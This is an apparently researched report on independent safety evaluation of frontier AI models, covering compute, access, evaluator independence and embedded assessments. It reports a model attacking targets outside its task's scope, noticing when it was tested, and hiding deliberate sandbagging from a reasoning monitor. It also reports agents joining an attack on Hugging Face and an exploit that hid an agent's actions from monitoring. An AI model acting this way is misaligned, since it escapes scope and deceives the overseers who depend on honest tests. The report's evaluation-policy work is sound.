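The size of the budget matters too. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using a larger budget for each attempt and some changes to the setup. Astra eventually settled five conjectures, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. It succeeded every time on two of the five, and only once in three completed attempts on two others.

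Suppose a model has a one in three chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A single attempt will miss the ability two times out of three. Three attempts will reveal it about 70% of the time, and it takes eight to get above 95%. Eight attempts at all 68 conjectures, at $300 per attempt, could cost $163,200 for one model.

This is a bigger problem for safety than for mathematics. One success proves that a model can do something dangerous, but one failure is poor evidence that it can't, and an attacker may be able to keep trying. An evaluator with little money can therefore sometimes show that a model is dangerous, but will struggle to show that it is safe. Evaluators may also be short of time. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which would have allowed one 72-hour attempt at each task in a test like this one and a day to study the results.

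A developer can spend far more on its own models. According to Epoch AI's web page tracking the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It is unclear from the total how much of OpenAI's success came from extra compute and how much from a better model or better methods. In September, Epoch AI had complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results.

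### Research on four GPUs

New safety tests often start as research, when an experiment reveals an unexpected way for models to fail. Much published AI research uses fairly little compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models (large, general-purpose models) used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

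The typical academic in the 2024 survey could also use about four GPUs. That may be enough for good research, or researchers may be choosing questions that four GPUs can handle. If they are, researchers outside the companies that own the largest models may not ask how those models behave, even when the companies would rather not ask either.

The evidence on whether compute makes research more influential is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* reports that compute seems to help papers get cited but doesn't guarantee it, and that some institutions with little compute produce highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also finds no guarantee, based on papers from leading language processing conferences. Among those from 2025 that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more GPUs.

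Both studies cover only existing papers, so they miss any projects that researchers dropped for lack of GPUs. Citations also don't show whether a developer or an official used the work. The results are therefore good evidence that people can do respected work with little compute, but weaker evidence about who shapes the rules.

### Does compute buy influence?

Some of the most influential work in AI safety needed almost no compute, including METR's idea that companies should publish safety frameworks. Choosing the problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark also took very little. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, picked all 68 conjectures himself and calls the selection "very personal and subjective". Google DeepMind helped indirectly, because it maintains the library that supplied 50 of the 68 formal statements. Epoch AI needed tens of thousands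 of dollars only for scoring models on the problems.

Falling costs are another reason to doubt that a lack of compute will keep outsiders from influencing safety standards and evaluations. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Epoch AI considers open-weight models such as DeepSeek's "not too far behind" the leading closed ones. An evaluator can often wait until a model that anyone can download has a similar ability, and study it there.

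Waiting for compute to get cheaper doesn't help with a release decision, though, because the developer needs to know whether its newest model is safe before anyone outside has a comparable one. Newer models can also be more expensive to test, as Astra was. Cheaper compute makes it easier for outsiders to show that an earlier verdict was wrong. That could damage a developer's reputation and so make it more careful next time, but it won't change a release that has already happened.

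Compute also lets an organisation choose which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." A developer with enough compute to run a thousand safety tests could be tempted to do the opposite and publish only the tests in which its model did nothing dangerous. An outsider with enough compute for ten tests can't tell what the other 990 found. Rules that require a developer to report every test it ran, with the budget for each, would reduce this advantage without giving anyone else more compute.

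Access to compute gives an organisation influence mainly over the evidence. A developer with plenty of compute can decide which models exist, how hard anyone looks for their dangerous abilities, and how much of what it finds to publish. Compute does not make the developer better at judging how much danger is acceptable, but others may defer to it on that too if it has produced most of the evidence.

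### Donated credits and public machines

Researchers who can't afford to test a closed model sometimes get credits from the company that makes it. The credits cover the cost of sending questions through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software use the model. Cloud companies also donate computing time.

Marciniak recognises that these gifts give universities tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but warns that they may steer research towards topics that suit the donor's platform. This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured. A study could compare the findings of researchers who received credits with those of similar researchers who paid for their own compute. But companies may give credits to people they already expect to be friendly, so a difference wouldn't prove that the credits changed anyone's mind.

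The donor can also withdraw its support. Marciniak notes that a provider's terms of service can define which research it permits and when it may suspend an account. A company can also let a grant run out, or retire the model version a researcher was studying, after which nobody can repeat the work. Researchers may consider these risks before publishing findings that embarrass the donor, even if nobody has threatened them.

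Credits may not cover a full evaluation either. A hypothetical $5,000 grant would pay for 16 attempts at $300 each, less than a quarter of one run of FrontierMath Erdős.

In a public computing programme, a government buys or rents the machines and researchers apply for time on them, so no developer can cut off a critic's access. But a legislature can cut the budget, and whoever reviews the applications decides which research goes ahead. The users also tend to come from institutions that are already strong. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities supplied about 71% of the users of the country's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Those universities also employ many of the people who need large computers, so the figures don't by themselves show that the allocation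 was unfair.

Public computing facilities can run open-weight models, but they can't run a closed model unless its developer shares the weights. They are therefore more useful for research on how models learn and fail than for testing an unreleased frontier model. To support such tests, a government could give evaluators money to pay the developer's usual prices for access. The evaluators would still have to accept the developer's terms of service, but they wouldn't be indebted to it for free access.

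The sums are small by the industry's standards. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. All those attempts at Erdős's conjectures cost $220,000, which OpenAI would spend in less than three minutes at that rate. A government that couldn't train a rival to Astra could still pay independent evaluators to test it many times.

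## What can evaluators learn with different kinds of model access, and who grants it?

An evaluator with enough money can send a released model as many questions as the developer's terms allow. But an ordinary customer can't buy access to Astra's weights, a version without safety filters, or time with the people who trained it. The developer decides who gets these kinds of access, and evaluators need them to answer some safety questions.

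*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. At the time, outside testers of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets an evaluator inspect and modify the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company built and uses the model. Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and would gain from wider access, so their argument is worth checking against newer evidence.

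### Six kinds of access

Anyone with an account can test the product that people actually use, which is enough to find out whether, for instance, a chatbot gives worse career advice to women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this black-box access, and that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee now looks too strong, given an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that Krywko describes. The experiment kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company staff.

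Testers with only public access also can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of its filters. If a chatbot won't help with a break-in, they can't tell whether the model declined or a separate program blocked the answer, so they don't know what the model would do if that program failed.

To measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, an evaluator needs an API without safety filters. A developer can switch off its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives an example of how much refusals can lower a model's score. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions about hands-on biology, against an expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound, the score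 rose to 90%, which implies 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete replies. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. An outsider with only the public model would know that Astra's ability lay between 63% and 90%, but not whether it was above or below the experts'.

Removing refusals doesn't always reveal more ability. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version of a model scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. An evaluator who tests only with the filters off also can't tell whether the filters work.

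Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. With access to this reasoning, an evaluator can look for signs that a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Apollo found this suspicion in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. (Apollo couldn't compare Astra with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo had no access to that model's reasoning.) Apollo therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, though an evaluator who saw only the behaviour might well have found them reassuring.

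Reasoning traces can't show thinking that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. In a more worrying test, OpenAI told Astra to get answers wrong on purpose without being caught. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes on a multiple-choice test, although it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reasoning traces have become less reliable evidence within one generation of models.

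Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Evaluators can use it to test whether someone, such as a thief with a copy of the weights, could cheaply bring out a dangerous ability that the model doesn't normally display. It won't show where the ability came from, and failing to bring it out doesn't prove the model lacks it. OpenAI accepts that more prompting or fine-tuning could draw out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers saw.

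White-box access is most useful for finding rare failures. Suppose that some string of 20 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, overrides its safety training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible strings, so a tester who can only send inputs has to rely on good guesses. A tester with white-box access can guide the search with gradients, which show how small changes to the input would push the model towards or away from a failure. She can also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, for signs that it detects when it is being tested. White-box access does not show whether managers ignored a warning before the model's release.

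Some questions require access to the developer's training records and staff. Casper and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of access because an evaluator could have all the weights and none of the documents. The records could help show, for example, whether a model has seen a test before. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of the flaws. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar concern about its own estimate of Astra's ability to do mathematics without written reasoning. Searching the training data might settle whether Astra had already seen the test material.

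Documents alone may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. But staff can't say how a finished model will act in a situation nobody has tried, so someone still has to run it.

### What Astra's evaluators got

Five outside organisations tested Astra before its release or contributed tests to the system card. The table shows what OpenAI reports about their access in its summaries of their work.

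| Evaluator | What it tested | Access described | Time described |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks outside the scope of a task; sabotage of safety research; whether others can follow the model's reasoning | Raw reasoning traces | "Limited", with no figure |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version, with visible reasoning for part of the time | Three days, two of them with reasoning |
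| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks | Ordinary and helpful-only versions, with classifiers off for tests of ability; two versions with safeguards | Not given |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Not given, apart from the isolated test environment | Not given |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | A version with safeguards on | Not given |

NPR reported that SecureBio had four days. OpenAI doesn't mention weights, fine-tuning or training records in these summaries, so nothing in them suggests that an outside evaluator had access to any of the three. It also doesn't say there whether the evaluators could publish without its approval, so readers can't tell whether an evaluator had other findings it wanted to publish but couldn't.

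Gaps like these make results harder to interpret. In its June 2026 card for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about the models' ability to do AI research. That agreement is stronger evidence if METR had a month with the weights than if it had a weekend with a public account. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard under which developers would disclose what a test measured, how they ran it and how its results affected their decisions. The standard, which staff of METR and SecureBio co-wrote, begins with chemical and biological tests.

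Testing periods are often short. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model, so the details need some caution. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the UK institute had three working days and its American counterpart had one week. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Anthropic reported this and released the model. Among recent models, GPT-5 had the longest documented testing period. METR got access four weeks before the release and worked on it for three weeks.

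### The UK institute's test of Astra

One of the tests in the table produced a finding nobody could have made with a public account. The UK institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

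In late September 2026 the institute published another result, for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the system card is lower, possibly because the set-up differed or the two counts included different things.

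A member of the public couldn't have run this test before the release, when its result could still affect the decision. After the release, the classifiers might have stopped a run halfway, and the tester wouldn't have known what Astra would have done next. She also wouldn't have seen Astra's full reasoning. In a group of runs that the institute examined closely, this reasoning showed that Astra had considered the limits of its task every time, so it hadn't overlooked them. Public users get summaries of the reasoning at best, and the institute found that up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

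In its reasoning, Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it knows to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The institute was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

OpenAI had also looked for similar behaviour. It planted a tempting target outside the scope of some very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never attacked it. The two tests differ in many ways, so neither refutes the other. But an outside evaluator with good access and its own test found a failure that OpenAI's test had not. To its credit, OpenAI published the finding in the model's system card, but it released the model anyway.

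### Invitations, bans and a safe harbour

Evaluators usually get deep access to a model by invitation from its developer. Freedom to Tinker describes an October 2024 workshop at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI explained that the company worked with outsiders in three ways: it had a network of red-teamers, arranged assessments by specialists such as government institutes, and supported independent research. OpenAI had a say in who took part in each.

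A company that invites evaluators in may also limit what they can reveal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered outside evaluators a place inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Under this offer, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that she expected redactions to be a political and commercial question.

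Researchers without an invitation can use an ordinary account, but they may lose it. OpenAI expects people who want help with a biological weapon to probe its models persistently, and it relies partly on blocks and bans to stop them. A researcher testing those defences has to send much the same messages. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more often with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher flagged this way might unknowingly be testing a more cautious model than other users get.

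Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and cite the proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2024) for a safe harbour to protect researchers who act in good faith. The legal part is a promise that a company won't sue researchers for testing its model, and the technical part is a promise not to close their accounts for it. Software security already has legal protections of this kind, rewards for people who report flaws, and rules about whom to tell. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that he handled AI flaws by writing a paper and posting it online.

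A safe harbour for researchers is difficult to offer because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Developers can more easily promise not to sue good-faith researchers than promise not to suspend their accounts, because they can examine someone's conduct afterwards before deciding whether to sue, but must decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious messages are still arriving. A university could vouch for its researchers in advance, so that the developer would no longer choose who qualifies, but independent researchers would then need a university to vouch for them.

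Developers have since moved more clearly towards approving particular people. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, updated for Astra, and Anthropic has offered to embed evaluators. Both could allow better tests than a public account does. But approval programmes do little for people the company would not have chosen, including those it has reason to dislike, and these are the people a safe harbour is meant for. Adan and colleagues still treat bans and legal threats as a problem in 2026.

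### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues summarise these conditions.

AEF-1's access condition requires at least open-ended querying, so that evaluators can choose their own questions instead of following an agreed list. Ideally, they would also have access to the model's internals. The evaluators of Astra seem to have had the minimum access, and SecureBio had more. But open-ended querying is still black-box access, so an evaluation could satisfy AEF-1 without access to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit.

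The evaluator also needs enough compute to run the planned tests, repeat them, and investigate unexpected results.

According to miclchen, AEF-1 advises that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially novel systems. The European Union's code of practice gives the same figure as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Apollo had three days with Astra, and cited the short period as a reason not to draw much from its results. Astra seems to count as novel, since it was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in any category. OpenAI could still reply that some tests need less time, and that Apollo had used similar ones on earlier models.

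Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. The UK institute designed a new test for Astra, which suggests that it had considerable freedom over what to test and how. Control over how results are presented depends on contracts and, often, on who is paying.

The last condition is transparency about methods, so that others can judge the work. Transparency can conflict with security, because a full description of a bioweapons test might be dangerous. Evaluators can partly resolve this conflict by publishing how they chose and scored the questions, but not the questions themselves.

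AEF-1 is useful to an evaluator who is already negotiating with a developer, since she can point to the 20 days and ask for them. Adan and colleagues object that it assumes the evaluator has sufficient access, so it doesn't help one whom no developer has invited. They distinguish design authority (control over what an evaluation tests and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the compute, data, funding and model access it runs on). In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's approval. Still, METR's dependence on developers shows that evaluators need more than design authority to be independent in practice.

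### Why developers restrict access, and possible answers

Developers' most serious reason for limiting access is security. Anyone who copies a model's weights can keep them, remove the model's refusals and run it without filters. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted its stored versions of Astra and tightened control over who could use them. The incident strengthened the case for outside scrutiny, but it also gave the company a better reason to give fewer people access to the model.

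The risk of misuse is another reason to withhold information. OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. It also kept its biological attack scenarios private, but showed some to selected third parties for comment. Few people would want OpenAI to publish the full report or all the scenarios.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for refusing an evaluator access, but it has some merit. Rivals would like to know how OpenAI trained Astra, and some evaluators work with several developers. But companies have an interest in exaggerating the problem. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" of verification than direct access to source code, and call it unsubstantiated. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of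 frontier developers, agrees that third-party assessments can add independence and expertise, but supports them only "where appropriate", which in practice is usually for the developer to decide.

Developers who fear theft of their models could offer what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Evaluators send code to the developer, which runs it on the model and returns the results without releasing the weights. In principle, evaluators can do everything except copy the model, including calculating gradients, studying activations and fine-tuning. No such interface is perfectly secure, and Carlini's research includes stealing part of a production language model. But developers already accept some of this risk when they sell access to the public, and they could monitor a few known evaluators much more closely than their customers.

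Evaluators could read training records and source code in a secure room at the company, without taking copies away. Confidentiality contracts could bar them from disclosing what they remember, as they do for auditors in other industries. So the usual objections justify controlling deep access carefully, but not refusing it to every outsider.

Evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust if the evaluator lacks privacy from the developer. A developer that sees the questions could train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. De facto white-box access makes this problem worse because everything the evaluator does runs on the developer's machines. A neutral host could protect both sides' secrets, but the developer would have to give the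 host a copy of the model.

Legislators could also give evaluators a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's invitation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals including independent bodies to certify models, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. It also warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law on frontier models could fail in the same way if it required an outside test without specifying which version of the model the evaluator gets, and for how long.

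## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Even a law that gave evaluators full access to a model wouldn't make them willing to criticise its developer. An evaluator is independent here if it would report the same findings whether or not the company liked them. Outsiders can't observe this, so they look for ways the company could put pressure on the evaluator. The company may pay it, decide whether to invite it back, control what it publishes, or offer its staff jobs or shares. An evaluator that is free of one of these pressures can still be under strong pressure from another.

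### Payment, access, publication and jobs

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised in six months. Nearly two years earlier, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share of a large philanthropic award at about $17 million. These promised sums may cover several years, so they don't show METR's annual income, but it clearly doesn't need fees from developers. It accepts free access and computing from the companies but, according to NPR, no other payment.

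Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and that such donations stayed below half of its funding. METR has since tightened this policy.

Redwood Research, which studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, is also a non-profit. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher alongside its evaluations. If the developers it evaluates might also buy the tool, Apollo has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

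The consulting firm Accenture has a plainer conflict. In September 2026 it became the first outside firm to embed evaluators at Anthropic, who were to have employee-like access. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed this. A damaging finding could therefore hurt sales of products that Accenture helps promote. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose. There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any findings, but its evaluators would be easier to trust without the other contract.

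METR can turn down fees, but it needs access to the companies' models. Its publications list includes six assessments of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring from March to November 2026, all of which required Anthropic's cooperation. Repeated work with one company makes METR better at the job, but it also makes a quarrel with that company more damaging. METR reduces this risk by working with several developers. It also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, so no single company could end its work. Even so, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

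Control over publication varies between projects by the same evaluator. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and accepted tighter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it redacted.

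That last restriction may matter more than the redactions themselves, because readers who don't know that a company removed the evidence for a claim will take the summary as complete. If they knew, they could trust the claim a little less or ask the company why it removed the evidence. Still, the published summary described an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI, so the terms didn't prevent the evaluators from publishing bad news.

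The last kind of dependence concerns people more than organisations. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some people with the skills to assess AI models may come from AI companies, and usually can't sell their shares in those companies for some time. Others may later want a job at a company they have assessed. METR's founder says the pay AI companies offer makes it harder for METR to recruit, so its staff presumably know what they could earn elsewhere. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

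An evaluator's owners can face the same temptation on a larger scale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, turned down the chance to be acquired by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values staying a separate company, but a possible sale of that size would give any evaluator's shareholders a strong interest in what the potential buyer thinks of the evaluator.

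### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, covering 473 plants, in which the researchers and the state's environmental regulator tested a different arrangement.

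The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the others with the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Separate teams later repeated some of the readings at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who made up a number could be caught. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

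Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

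Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at once. They told the truth more often at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from choosing more honest people. This finding carries over best to AI, where evaluators often defend their independence by pointing to their integrity.

But the experiment changed several incentives together, and some of them would be hard to reproduce in AI. A second team could measure the same chimney a few days later and get roughly the right answer, but there is no such measurement of whether a model is safe. Having a second evaluator repeat a particular test would catch invented results. It would not catch the more likely problem, which is an evaluator who chooses an easier test or describes a worrying result mildly.

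Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, and their work was fairly standard, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for deception or biological risk, and they aren't interchangeable. The plants had to submit to an audit, but a developer can usually decline one. A regulator also read the Gujarat reports and could punish a plant. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that companies would also need a duty to fix what the testers find. Without that duty, honest reports might not make AI models safer, even though they made plants in Gujarat cleaner.

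The numbers from Gujarat are also a poor guide to how biased AI evaluations are now. METR doesn't take fees from developers, so paying it from a central fund would change its incentives little. The experiment applies more directly to commercial evaluators.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher examine its internal records. The three published their findings on 26 August, reporting that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This was embarrassing for OpenAI, and METR was free to report it partly because it wasn't charging a fee.

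OpenAI still decided how long the investigators could stay. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators were free to publish unwelcome conclusions but didn't have time to check all the evidence behind them.

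On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model through its training and ask the staff about it, but also needs the company's goodwill every day.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how to keep such evaluators independent, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

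- Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
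- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fail the first condition because Accenture does other business with the company. The free computing that METR receives is harder to classify. It is valuable, and a company could stop providing it, but METR says it uses the computing partly for the evaluations themselves. The fourth condition would protect evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, and within weeks a dispute at OpenAI suggested that this gap was important.

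Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

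Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI disputes these accounts. On 9 October, its research leaders said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They denied that the three were dismissed for raising safety concerns. Their statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gave no details of the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

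Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. The company has a legitimate interest in its secrets, and a researcher could break the rules on sharing them while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had earlier written in public that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI simply punished open criticism, but the company could tolerate public criticism and still be stricter about private conversations with METR.

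The effect on evaluations may be much the same whoever is right. Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for and which official explanation to doubt. If they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to say less. Wang warned that others could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. No one has measured whether OpenAI's staff now talk less freely. That would be difficult, because people who are afraid to speak to an evaluator may not answer a survey either.

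### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR, but OpenAI didn't end the relationship. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors' terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
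| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal use | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
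| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning, listed in METR's row, is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are public in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI will pay for compute. Transluce can ask for more access as it works and publish what OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do in the summer.

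The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. If the worst finding concerns a model that OpenAI never releases, the public may not hear of it, although the committee could act on it.

OpenAI promised Apollo that it won't withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may still do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

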